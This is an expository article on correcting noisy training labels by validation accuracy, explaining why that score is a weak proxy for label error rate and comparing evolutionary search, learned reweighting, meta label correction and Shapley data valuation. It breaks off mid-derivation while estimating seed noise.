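# Correcting training labels by validation accuracy, and when that measure misleads

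## What is being optimised when labels are corrected by validation accuracy?

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs or X-rays into healthy and diseased. A training procedure derives the sorting rule from examples that have already been assigned a class. These assigned classes are the training labels.

Some training labels are usually wrong. Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, trace the errors to poor information, expert mistakes, disagreement among experts, and encoding errors, which they put at around five percent in real databases. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, report that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, show that the share can vary widely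 even within one set of images. In CIFAR-10N, a collection of human labels for small photographs, it ranges from 9.0% to 40.2% depending on which of the annotators' answers one keeps.

Checking every label by hand takes a lot of work, so a popular automatic method is to change some labels, retrain the classifier, and keep the changes if the new classifier scores higher on a separate set of examples with trustworthy labels. This method doesn't require a theory of where the errors came from, but it does require the score to be related to the errors, and the two are less closely related than they seem.

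### How labels go wrong

Researchers call wrong labels "label noise" and sort it by what the chance of an error depends on.

With random noise, every label has the same probability δ of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to name any of the other classes. With ten classes and δ = 0.18, each wrong class appears 2% of the time. A clerk's accidental keystrokes produce something close to this.

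In class-dependent noise, the probability of each wrong label depends only on the true class. Song and colleagues give the example of a dog, which people confuse with a cat more often than with a fish. A table of probabilities with one row per true class describes this noise completely, because every dog has the same chance of being labelled a cat, a fish or any other class.

When label noise depends on features, some examples are more likely to be mislabelled than others. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a sharp one. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) give an example from photographs, where lowering the contrast on a dog until its fur and snout disappear leaves a silhouette that passes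 for a black cat. In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025), ten independent rounds of simulated feature-dependent noise repeatedly mislabelled the same examples, while class-dependent noise spread evenly within each class.

The names are not standard. Frénay and Kabán call feature-dependent noise "not at random". Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls it "at random" and reserves "not at random" for errors that an adversary chooses.

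### The retrain-and-score loop

The correction loop starts with a training set of n examples, some wrongly labelled, and a validation set of m examples, kept out of training, whose labels are treated as correct. The validation set is usually much smaller than the training set, as in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026). A person, a search program or a gradient calculation proposes labels for the training set. Each round trains a classifier on the proposed labels, using the same training procedure every time, then counts how many validation examples the classifier gets right and uses the count to decide what to keep. Validation accuracy is therefore the search's fitness function.

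*BoostClean* (Krishnan, Franklin and colleagues, 2017) describes a system almost exactly like this. The user supplies a dirty training set, held-out examples with correct labels, and a training function that the system treats as a black box. From a library of error detectors and repairs, the system picks the combination that most improves accuracy on the held-out examples. The paper calls these examples a test set, but they are a validation set in the sense used here, because the search uses them to choose. Most of the errors it considered were in the features, such as a missing value typed as "-999", but a repair could also change a label or delete a record.

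The 2021 "Data-Centric AI" competition used the same arrangement. Entrants received 2,067 training and 813 validation images of handwritten Roman numerals and a fixed neural network, and could change only the data. Motamedi, Sakharnykh and Kaldewey (2021) explain these rules in *A Data-Centric Approach for Training Deep Neural Networks with Less Data*, their account of a winning entry. More recently, AI agents have proposed the changes. In the benchmark of *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), an agent may rewrite the script that selects the training data but may not touch the training recipe or the evaluation code. Because the procedure is fixed, a change in the score comes from the data, apart from seed noise, which is the variation between two trainings on identical data that differ only in their random choices.

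A proposal can remove a suspicious example from training, reweight it, or relabel it. Reweighting keeps the label and multiplies the example's contribution to the training loss by some number; a weight of zero amounts to removal. Relabelling keeps the example and replaces its label.

Removing, relabelling and reweighting examples carry different risks. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (1999) worried that a filter may throw away correctly labelled exceptions because they look just like errors. Relabelling an exception is worse than removing it, since it adds a new error to the data. Even when a label is wrong, if there are more than two classes, one still has to find the right one. The method of Li and colleagues proposed the correct replacement for between 39% and 93% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset and network. Reweighting can improve a classifier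 a good deal, but it leaves every wrong label in the data.

### Two quantities

Write $y'$ for a candidate label vector, meaning one proposed label for each of the n training examples, and $y^*$ for the true labels. The label error rate of the candidate is

$$E(y') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,y'_i \neq y^*_i\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. So E is just the share of labels that are still wrong. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, use the same formula to grade correction methods.

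Now let $f_{y'}$ be the classifier that the fixed procedure produces from $y'$, and let the validation set consist of inputs $v_j$ with trusted labels $u_j$. The validation accuracy of the candidate is

$$A(y') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\,f_{y'}(v_j) = u_j\,]$$

Someone repairing a dataset wants E to be low, but computing E requires the true training labels, which are what the repair is trying to recover. Researchers can compute it in experiments where they corrupt good labels on purpose or hold back a verified copy. Everyone else uses A as a proxy and hopes that raising it lowers E. The training labels enter the formula for A only through the classifier, and the validation examples are separate from the training examples.

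### From a label to the score

Correcting one wrong training label can affect A only through three steps, each of which loses information.

A label has to change the model before it can affect validation accuracy. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, each of which averages the effects of several examples. Motamedi and colleagues say that a few bad examples hardly matter because the others in the batch dilute their effect, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, reduces it further. Many different label vectors therefore lead to nearly the same model.

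Random noise has a sharper version of this, which Diochnos covers for two classes. Suppose each label flips with probability η, below one half. A classifier that is truly wrong on a share R of examples disagrees with the noisy labels on a share

$$(1-\eta)R + \eta(1-R) = \eta + (1-2\eta)R$$

of them. With η = 0.2, a classifier with 5% true error disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one with 10% true error disagrees with 26%. The noise has squeezed the gap but kept the order. Given enough data, then, a procedure that picks the best-fitting classifier will end up in about the same place whether a fifth of the labels are wrong or none are.

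Large neural networks can memorise individual examples, and in the experiments of Li and colleagues they reproduced 99–100% of the wrong labels. Song and colleagues show a clear loss of test accuracy from 40% random noise, even with the usual precautions against memorising. Yet Li and colleagues could still tell most of the wrong labels from the right ones using only the final network and its labelled training data. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, their method reached an AUC between 0.94 and 0.96, on a ranking score where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. So in such a network, much of the information about wrong labels gets through the first step, but the retrain-and-score loop doesn't use it.

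The loop uses only the model's predictions on m validation inputs. A network may have memorised a wrong label for one odd photograph without changing its output on any validation photograph. Only the winning class counts, so a "dog" at 51% confidence and a "dog" at 99% are the same prediction. How much information this discards depends on the classifier. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) reports an experiment on genetic reads from viruses in which the probability of mislabelling a training example rose in steps from 0 to 0.95. One classifier made largely the same predictions throughout. The predictions of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, began to shift only at about 0.75, while those of a neural network changed erratically.

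The last step in computing A is to count the correct validation predictions. If a correction fixes two predictions and breaks two others, A does not change. Knowing which predictions changed might have helped identify the training labels that mattered, but the count does not include that information.

The competition's 813 validation images allow 814 possible scores, so one retraining yields less than ten bits of information. Even if each of the 2,067 training images could carry only two possible labels, there would be about 10^622 ways to label them, so huge numbers of label vectors must share a score. That alone does not show that bad label vectors share scores with good ones, but it is easy to see how they could.

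### Same score, different labels

In an invented example, a training set contains 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, 100 of them wrongly labelled, and a validation set contains another 200. The classifier gives each photograph the most common label among the fifteen training photographs most similar to it.

Ten of the 100 wrong labels belong to photographs of one fluffy breed of dog, labelled "cat". These photographs are close together, and they change the result of the vote on four validation photographs of the same breed. The other 90 errors are scattered among similar photographs with correct labels, which outvote them. Correction P fixes the ten dog labels and 50 of the scattered errors. Correction Q fixes the same ten but also changes 50 scattered labels that were correct.

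| | Wrong labels (of 1,000) | E | Correct predictions (of 200) | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 10% | 180 | 90% |
| Correction P | 40 | 4% | 184 | 92% |
| Correction Q | 140 | 14% | 184 | 92% |

A search that selects by A would not favour P over Q, and would choose either over the original labels, even though Q leaves the dataset with 40 more errors than it started with.

Label accuracy and classifier performance can also diverge on real data. Nguyen and colleagues ran several correction methods on OrganAMNIST, a set of medical images in which an automatic labeller had mislabelled 17.9% of the examples. Their own method, Canola, and an older one called Docta each reduced the error rate to 14.8%. They then trained the same small network on each version and tested it on clean data, scoring it by F1, an accuracy-like measure that gives every class equal weight. The network scored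 86.83 with the uncorrected labels, 87.10 with Docta's and 82.68 with Canola's, so Canola's corrections made the classifier worse even though they reduced the label errors. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it matters which examples a method corrects as well as how many, which seems right, though they don't identify the examples responsible.

They also had a case in the other direction, on questions from Yahoo! Answers, where a method called SELC raised the error rate from 40.0% to 40.4% while F1 rose from 58.55 to 59.39. A difference that small could easily be seed noise, so it is weak evidence. In their noisier settings the two measures mostly improved together, sometimes by a lot. On one set of news articles, Canola cut the error rate from 44.1% to 16.4% and raised F1 from 58.71 to 83.29.

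The arrangement of the errors matters too. Islam and colleagues compared datasets with similar amounts of noise from different sources, and found that two well-known methods for training on noisy labels failed on one kind of noise but not the other.

### A better classifier or a truer dataset

Someone who corrects labels may want a classifier that makes fewer mistakes on new inputs, or a dataset whose labels are correct.

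Krishnan and colleagues aimed to improve the model, not to make every record correct, and they warned that the two goals are "not necessarily aligned". In their extreme example, a company's number of employees is missing from the records exactly when the sale fell into one particular class. The missing value is an error, but it predicts that class perfectly, so filling it in may hurt the model. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) likewise separates cleaning data before machine learning from cleaning it for machine learning, and cites evidence that cleaning does not necessarily improve the model.

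The second aim is fairly common. Frénay and Kabán point to medical studies that estimate how common a disease is, where wrong labels bias the estimate whatever their effect on a classifier. Li and colleagues consider a buyer or regulator who wants to know whether a batch of labels is acceptable. Correction Q would serve these people very badly.

Validation accuracy is direct evidence for the first aim only. It measures how well a classifier does on a sample of inputs, which is roughly what we want to know if those inputs resemble the ones it will be used on later. Treating a higher score as evidence of truer training labels also assumes that truer labels raised the score. Sometimes they do. When Li and colleagues removed the examples their method had flagged, nearly all of them wrongly labelled, test accuracy rose in all 22 noisy image settings, by 11.5 points on average, and removing the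 same number of random examples did not have this effect. But scores also rise for other reasons. In the Roman numeral competition, the team of Motamedi and colleagues went from 64% to 69% on the test set by cleaning and rebalancing the data, and then to 83% by adding several thousand new images, a larger gain that did not involve correcting old labels.

A score that doesn't change is no easier to interpret. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes a dataset of 870,514 apps in which three detectors agreed on 7,598 suspicious labels. Neither removing those apps nor flipping their labels improved the model, and the largest change in AUC was a loss of 0.0055. The detectors may have been wrong. But the suspicious labels made up less than 1% of the data, so even if all of them were false, we shouldn't expect correcting them to noticeably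 change an average over 261,155 test apps.

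## How do existing methods turn validation accuracy into label changes?

A single validation accuracy score for a whole training set doesn't show which labels to change, so methods that rely on it need a way to link it to individual examples. Evolutionary search scores many versions of the training set and recombines the best ones. Gradient methods calculate during training how a small change to each example would affect the classifier's performance on the validation set. Data valuation assigns each example a value for its contribution to validation accuracy, and people treat a low value as a sign of a wrong label.

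### Evolutionary search

James and Collomosse (2016), in *Evolutionary Data Purification for Social Media Classification*, tried to sort Facebook photographs by theme, such as food, sports or family. Twenty college-aged volunteers labelled one another's photographs, about 5,000 in all, with nine themes. To get more training data, James and Collomosse added about 23,000 unchecked pictures from Google image searches. They then had about 25,000 training pictures, plus validation and test sets of about 1,700 Facebook photographs each. Each theme had its own yes-or-no classifier.

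They chose the training pictures with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection. A candidate is a string of bits, one per training picture, where 1 keeps the picture in training and 0 leaves it out. For each theme, the search goes like this:

1. Create 50 random candidates.
2. For each candidate, train a linear support vector machine (a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary) on the pictures whose bit is 1.
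3. Score each classifier on the validation set.
4. Copy the best 20% of candidates, which is ten, unchanged into the next generation. This is called elitism.
5. Fill the other 40 places with offspring. Draw two parents at random, favouring those with high scores, cut both strings at the same random point, and join the first part of one to the second part of the other (crossover). Then flip each bit with a probability of 1% (mutation).
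6. Go back to step 2, and stop after 250 generations.

James and Collomosse call the score in step 3 "precision", which normally means the share of "yes" answers that are right. But their formula counts correct "no" answers too, so the score is validation accuracy.

This procedure scores whole candidates, not individual pictures. A harmful picture disappears only because the candidates that contain it tend to score lower and leave fewer copies, and this effect is weak. If the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the score, a candidate with 91% accuracy is only about 1% more likely to be a parent than one with 90%, so most of the selection probably comes from elitism. Mutation also flips about 250 of the 25,000 bits in every offspring, and the offspring's score doesn't separate the effects of those flips.

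James and Collomosse tried four ways of turning a picture into numbers for the classifier. They also used the selected pictures to train a non-linear classifier, which would have been too slow to train inside the search. These are their mean results over the nine themes and five splits of the data:

| Picture features | Linear, before | Linear, after | Non-linear, before | Non-linear, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
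| Neural network | 12.2 | 24.4 | 23.0 | 30.8 |
| Neural network, tuned on the project's pictures | 19.4 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 30.1 |
| Hand-designed, with colour | 10.7 | 27.8 | 19.4 | 26.6 |
| Hand-designed, without colour | 10.7 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 24.8 |

The paper calls these figures precision too, and here the term is probably correct. They can't be accuracies, since a yes-or-no classifier that was right 12.2% of the time would be right 87.8% with its answers reversed. So the search seems to have optimised one quantity and improved another, which is mildly encouraging.

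The gains are large, but they are little evidence that the search finds wrong labels. The search can drop a picture but can't relabel it, and it may drop pictures whose labels are correct. A Google picture of a tennis match may be a good example of "sports" but so unlike a Facebook snapshot that the classifier does better without it. James and Collomosse don't report how many of the dropped pictures had wrong labels.

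The selection also depends on the classifier used in the search. With the colour features, the non-linear classifier's score for friends and relationships fell from 13.7 to 2.9 when it was trained on the pictures selected for the linear one.

A search with 50 candidates in each of 250 generations needs 12,500 scores. The ten survivors in each generation don't need retraining, which leaves about 10,000 training runs for one theme and one split. This took 2.2 hours on two six-core processors. The search covers only a tiny sample of the more than 10^7,500 possible selections. James and Collomosse stopped at 250 generations because the improvement levelled off, and they warned of an "increasing risk of over fitting to the validation set" if the search continued.

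### Gradient methods

Training a large neural network ten thousand times is infeasible, so gradient methods train it once and adjust the examples during training. The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter of the classifier, and each training step changes the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

Validation accuracy has no useful gradient. A small change to the parameters usually changes no validation predictions, so the slope is zero, and when a prediction does change, the accuracy jumps. Gradient methods therefore replace accuracy with validation loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the trusted label. Two dogs recognised with 51% and 99% confidence count equally towards accuracy but contribute losses of 0.67 and 0.01, so the loss can reflect effects too small to change a prediction. However,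 this loss is a proxy for validation accuracy, which is itself a proxy for the label error rate.

The thing being adjusted has to vary smoothly as well. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, gave each training example a weight $w_i$ of zero or more. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on training example i when the classifier has parameters θ, and let L(θ) be the average loss on the validation set. The best weights solve a two-level problem:

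$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; L(\theta^*(w)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training with the weights w. The outer problem is to find weights that give the trained classifier a low validation loss. This is the same retrain-and-score loop, with weights instead of labels and loss instead of accuracy, and solving it exactly would still require a full training run for every w.

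The shortcut is to look only one training step ahead. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of $\ell_i$ at the current parameters, and η for the step size. After one weighted step the parameters are

$$\theta'(w) = \theta - \eta \sum_{i} w_i\, g_i$$

and the validation loss depends on $w_i$ only through θ′. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L(\theta'(w))}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\; \nabla L(\theta')^{\top} g_i$$

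Ren and colleagues evaluate this slope at w = 0, where θ′ is the same as θ. There $\nabla L$ is the average gradient of the validation examples, $\bar g$. Giving example i a little weight then lowers the validation loss at the rate $\eta\,\bar g^{\top} g_i$, so they set

$$w_i \propto \max(\bar g^{\top} g_i,\; 0)$$

and scale the weights in each batch so that they add up to one.

An example therefore gains influence if its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the average validation gradient, and loses influence if it points in the opposite direction. Suppose a classifier has two parameters and $\bar g$ = (2, 1). A training example with gradient (1, 1) scores 3 and gets a positive weight, while one with gradient (−1, −1) scores −3 and gets zero weight. An example with gradient (1, −2) may have a correct label, but it scores 0 and also gets zero weight because training on it would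 not lower the validation loss.

A wrong label tends to produce a gradient that points the wrong way. In a simple two-class model that gives an input x the probability p of being a dog, the gradient for that input is (p − y)x, where y is 1 for the label "dog" and 0 for "cat". If p is 0.6, the correct label "dog" gives −0.4x and the wrong label "cat" gives 0.6x, in the opposite direction. The gradient for a similar dog in the validation set will point roughly the same way as the first gradient and opposite to the second. If the validation set contains nothing similar, the dot product of the training and validation gradients is close to zero for either label. In a deep network, Ren and colleagues find the same two factors at every layer, the similarity of the inputs and the similarity of the gradients.

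They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40% random label noise and 1,000 clean validation images. Test accuracy rose from 68.0% with ordinary training to 86.9%. But random weights reached 86.1%, so nearly all of that gain could have come without any information about which labels were wrong. When all the wrong labels named the same class, random weights reached only 69.5%, while learned weights reached 86.7% and were zero for most mislabelled images.

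*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaces the separate weights with a small network that converts an example's current training loss into a weight. The network's update has the same alignment term. But two examples with equal losses always get equal weights, even if one is mislabelled and the other is merely unusual.

### From weights to new labels

Giving an example zero weight removes a wrong label's effect on training but doesn't correct the label. *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais, 2019) adds a second network that takes an example's features and its given label and produces a soft label. A soft label gives a probability for every class, such as 80% dog, 15% cat and 5% fish. The classifier then trains on these soft labels.

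The derivation barely changes. Write $q_{ic}$ for the probability that the soft label of example i gives to class c, and $g_{ic}$ for the gradient that the example would have if its label were c. The training gradient is the sum of the $g_{ic}$ weighted by the $q_{ic}$, so a soft label amounts to one weight per class, and

$$\frac{\partial L(\theta')}{\partial q_{ic}} = -\eta\; \nabla L(\theta')^{\top} g_{ic}$$

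The method raises the probability of class c in an example's soft label if training on the example with label c would lower the validation loss. It uses this signal to update the correction network's parameters rather than each soft label separately, so the labels of examples with similar features and the same given label change in similar ways. In their main experiments, Zheng and colleagues looked five steps ahead instead of one, which raised accuracy only when the noise level was above 60%.

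The correction network never receives the true label of a noisy example. Training raises the probability of any label that lowers the validation loss, whether that label is true or false.

Zheng and colleagues tested meta label correction on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clean images, averaging the results over two kinds of noise and ten noise levels. It reached 86.8% test accuracy, compared with 65.1% for Meta-Weight-Net and 86.6% for gold loss correction, an older method that uses the clean images to estimate one table of class-to-class error rates. Its lead over gold loss correction was larger on a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors, where it reached 75.8% and both other methods reached 73.7%, but the clean set there was also larger, at 50,000 images.

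Looking ahead takes a lot of computation because it requires second derivatives, which describe how the training gradient changes when the labels change. Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning*, avoid them by adding a constraint that the classifier is fully trained on the corrected labels, instead of differentiating through a training step. The constraint is met when the gap between G, the current loss on the corrected noisy data, and the lowest G that training could reach is zero. Each update then moves along the gradient of the clean loss plus a multiple of the gradient of this gap, and both are first derivatives.

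The plain version of this idea did badly, even though the loss on the clean images fell. The classifier now trained directly on those images, and it overfitted because there were only 1,000 of them. Nguyen and Ta's revised version, EBOMLC, shortens the look-ahead to a single step, mixes the correction network's output into the clean loss, and relaxes the constraint when the clean and noisy gradients pull the correction network in opposite directions. These test accuracies are averages over three runs with random noise and 2% of the training images clean. CIFAR-100 is a similar set with 100 classes.

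| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% noise | CIFAR-10, 80% noise | CIFAR-100, 40% noise | CIFAR-100, 80% noise | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold loss correction | 86.20 | 64.38 | 56.82 | 23.27 | 0.33× |
| Meta label correction | 86.08 | 74.10 | 39.06 | 15.58 | 2.28× |
| Plain first-order version | 67.56 | 67.58 | 15.98 | 12.06 | 2.32× |
| EBOMLC | 89.58 | 76.02 | 58.15 | 35.41 | 1.00× |

EBOMLC is more accurate than the original meta label correction in all these settings and takes less than half the time. It has two hyperparameters that Nguyen and Ta tuned by hand, and a bad choice of one of them made accuracy collapse at 80% noise. The original method looks weaker in Nguyen and Ta's experiments than in its own paper. On CIFAR-100, it was less accurate than gold loss correction in six of the seven noise settings they tried, and it took roughly seven times as long to train.

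They also compared the corrected labels with the true ones. They report that on the CIFAR-10 training images with 40% noise, the original correction network struggled to reach 60% accuracy, which is what leaving every label alone would have given. The classifier trained on these corrections still got 86.1% of the test images right. Nguyen and Ta take the label accuracy from a chart of results by class and give no overall rate. Zheng and colleagues had a better result in their own check, where the network on average kept the correct labels and changed the wrong ones. Still, in Nguyen and Ta's comparison, the method produced a good classifier while apparently doing almost nothing to reduce the label error rate. This is possible because a classifier can learn well from labels with random errors.

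### Data valuation

The simplest data value is the leave-one-out value. Let V(S) be the validation accuracy of a classifier trained on a set S of examples, and let D be the whole training set. The leave-one-out value of example i is

$$V(D) - V(D \setminus \{i\})$$

or the accuracy lost by removing it. A negative value means that the classifier does better without the example.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training examples. It averages what example i adds to every possible subset of the others:

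$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S) \right]$$

Equivalently, the value of example i is the average change in accuracy when i is added to the training set, taken over all possible orders of adding the examples one at a time to an empty set. Ghorbani and Zou show that, up to a constant factor, this is the only formula that meets three conditions: an example that never changes the score gets zero, two examples that always contribute equally get equal values, and if the score is a sum of parts, an example's value is the sum of its values for those parts.

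In an invented example, the training set has three nearly identical photographs of dogs. A and B are correctly labeled "dog", but C is mislabeled "cat". The classifier gives any similar photograph the majority label, and tosses a coin if there is a tie or no training data. The validation set contains only similar photographs of dogs. Average validation accuracy is 100% after training on A, B, both, or all three photographs. It is 50% with no training data or with C and one of the others, and 0% with C alone.

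Removing A or B lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, so each has a leave-one-out value of 50 points. Removing C changes nothing, so the wrong label has a value of zero. For the Shapley values we need the six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +50 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | +50 | +50 | −50 |
| B, A, C | 0 | +50 | 0 |
| B, C, A | +50 | +50 | −50 |
| C, A, B | +50 | +50 | −50 |
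| C, B, A | +50 | +50 | −50 |
| **Average** | **+41.7** | **+41.7** | **−33.3** |

The Shapley value detects C because it includes small training sets in which A and B are not both present to outvote C. In a large training set, almost every example has neighbours that make up for its absence, so most leave-one-out values are close to zero whether the label is right or wrong.

To find wrong labels, people sort the examples by value and inspect the lowest-valued ones first. Ghorbani and Zou tried this on 3,000 emails with 600 flipped labels, 1,000 flower photographs with 100 wrong labels, and 1,000 clothing images with 100 wrong labels. They used a different type of classifier for each dataset and a separate set of 1,000 examples for scoring. Sorting by Shapley value found the wrong labels early in all three. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for the flowers but was close to random inspection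 for the other two. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) also found that leave-one-out was far behind Shapley values at detecting wrong numerical targets, though it beat random scores.

Wrong labels should get low Shapley values if swapping a bad example for a clean one never lowers the score, whatever else is in the training set. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) considers training sets that meet this condition, as the three photographs do. The difference between a clean and a bad example's Shapley values is a weighted average of the effects of such swaps, so no bad example can rank above a clean one. The paper also proves that without this condition, Shapley values may be no better than guesswork for telling which of two datasets is more useful.

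A correctly labelled example can also have a low value. Ghorbani and Zou valued face photographs by how much each one helped a gender classifier perform on a more balanced population. Every photograph with a negative value showed a man, and men were over-represented in the training set. The negative values are more likely to reflect that imbalance than a labelling error that affected only men.

The values also depend on the validation inputs. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the features of validation examples and left the training set unchanged. The values shrank towards zero and fewer were positive. A rule that flags examples with values of zero or below as suspicious would therefore have flagged more examples in the same training set.

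Whether the score should count correct predictions or use probabilities depends on whether the goal is more accurate labels or a better classifier. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) compares the two for classifiers that predict by a vote among the most similar training examples. Valuing training examples by probabilities found more of the wrong labels, but many of these had little effect on the model. Valuing them by correct predictions missed wrong labels that didn't change the outcome of a vote, but identified the examples whose removal raised accuracy.

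Computing exact Shapley values for n examples would require 2^n trainings, one for every subset. Ghorbani and Zou instead draw random orders and average the changes. With 1,000 examples, 200 random orders would take 200,000 trainings. They skip many of these by stopping each order once the accuracy is so close to its final value that the difference could be sampling error in the validation set, and counting the remaining contributions as zero. Even so, methods that retrain are so slow that *Losing is for Cherishing*, a 2025 paper on valuing data through machine unlearning, valued only 1,000 examples per dataset.

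For nearest-neighbour classifiers there is an exact shortcut that needs no training at all. For other models, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, review ways to estimate leave-one-out effects without retraining. The best known, the influence function, estimates that removing example i raises the validation loss by

$$\frac{1}{n}\; \bar g^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

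where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This is the alignment score of the gradient methods with a correction for curvature. It assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have, and in the tests of Tan and colleagues on image networks the estimates correlated poorly with actual retraining.

### What each approach costs and what it can change

| Method | Trainings | Trusted examples in the tests above | What it does to an example |
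|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | About 10,000 per theme and split | About 1,700 | Keeps or drops it |
| Learned reweighting | One, taking about three times as long as usual | 100 to 1,000 on CIFAR-10 | Changes its weight |
| Meta label correction | One, with extra cost for looking ahead | 1,000 on CIFAR-10 | Gives it a new soft label |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 1,000 | Ranks it for inspection |
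| Shapley value, random orders | Up to n per order | 1,000 | Ranks it for inspection |

Only meta label correction proposes a new label. One could extend the genetic algorithm to relabel by storing a class instead of a bit for each example, but with ten classes this would increase the number of possible candidates from 2^n to 10^n for n examples. Data values only rank the examples, and whoever reads the ranking decides what to do with them.

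The trusted sets are small because trusted labels are expensive. *KAIROS* (2025), which presents another valuation method, uses 300 clean validation examples to evaluate 10,000 noisy training examples in most of its experiments. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) validates on noisy examples drawn from the training set instead of clean ones.

Trusted examples can also be used directly for training. In the test where all errors pointed to one class, Ren and colleagues first trained a network on the noisy labels, stopping early to limit memorisation. They then trained it further on the same 100 clean images that guided their weights. This network reached 85.2% accuracy, against 86.7% for learned reweighting. With about 1,000 clean images, further training caught up with reweighting. With only 15, it did much worse, while reweighting lost just two points. Reweighting therefore helped most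 when there were very few trusted examples, which is also when a validation score provides the least information about any particular label.

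## How much does validation accuracy move when wrong labels are fixed?

Suppose a training set has 10,000 labels, 500 of them wrong, and fixing all 500 would raise validation accuracy from 90% to 92%. If someone fixes them one at a time and retrains after each fix, the 500 changes in accuracy add up to 2 points, whatever the order, so each fix raises accuracy by an average of 0.004 points.

If fixing 500 labels raises accuracy by 2 points on a validation set of 1,000 examples, the net gain is 20 correct predictions, or an average of 0.04 per fix. Even if no fix spoils a correct prediction, at most 20 of the 500 can raise the score, and the rest leave it unchanged. A search that keeps a change only when the score rises would therefore discard at least 96% of the correct fixes. If it also keeps changes that leave the score unchanged, it will keep many that introduce wrong labels, because most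 of those don't move the score either.

The 2 points are an assumption, and a fix can easily be worth less. In one experiment on the mildest version of CIFAR-10N, Li and colleagues removed about 2,600 of 50,000 training photographs, and accuracy rose from 94.6% to 96.3%. Of the removed photographs, 93% were wrongly labelled. The gain was 0.0007 points per removed photograph, about a sixth of the figure above, though the training set was also five times larger, so each label mattered less. These figures are averages, and an error in a rare subgroup may have no similar validation example that a fix could improve.

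### How noisy is the score?

The smallest possible change in the score is one prediction, or 0.1 points, which is already worth 25 average fixes.

The score also depends on which 1,000 examples happen to be in the validation set. For a classifier with accuracy p and m validation examples, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

which at 90% accuracy is 0.95 points. This is almost half the benefit of fixing all 500 labels.

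Scoring both classifiers on the same validation set gives a more precise comparison, because both are tested on the same easy and hard examples. Only the examples that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If the new classifier fixes b of the old one's errors and makes c new ones on a validation set of m examples, the difference is (b − c)/m, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/m. Suppose m is 1,000 and correcting all 500 wrong labels fixes 30 errors and introduces 10. Accuracy then improves by 2 points with a standard error of 0.63, compared with 1.3 if each classifier had its own validation set. The paired comparison can therefore detect the effect of correcting all 500 labels. It can't reliably detect the effect of correcting a single label that changes one prediction, because the difference and its standard error are both 0.1 points.

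Accuracy also varies because of seed noise, which in a neural network comes from the random starting parameters and the random order of the training examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) tested 500 seeds and found that accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%.

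Seed noise is larger on a smaller validation set, and Jordan's results allow us to estimate by how much. In fully trained networks, errors on different images were almost independent. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the two were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get example i wrong. With independent errors, the variance of accuracy between runs is

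$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

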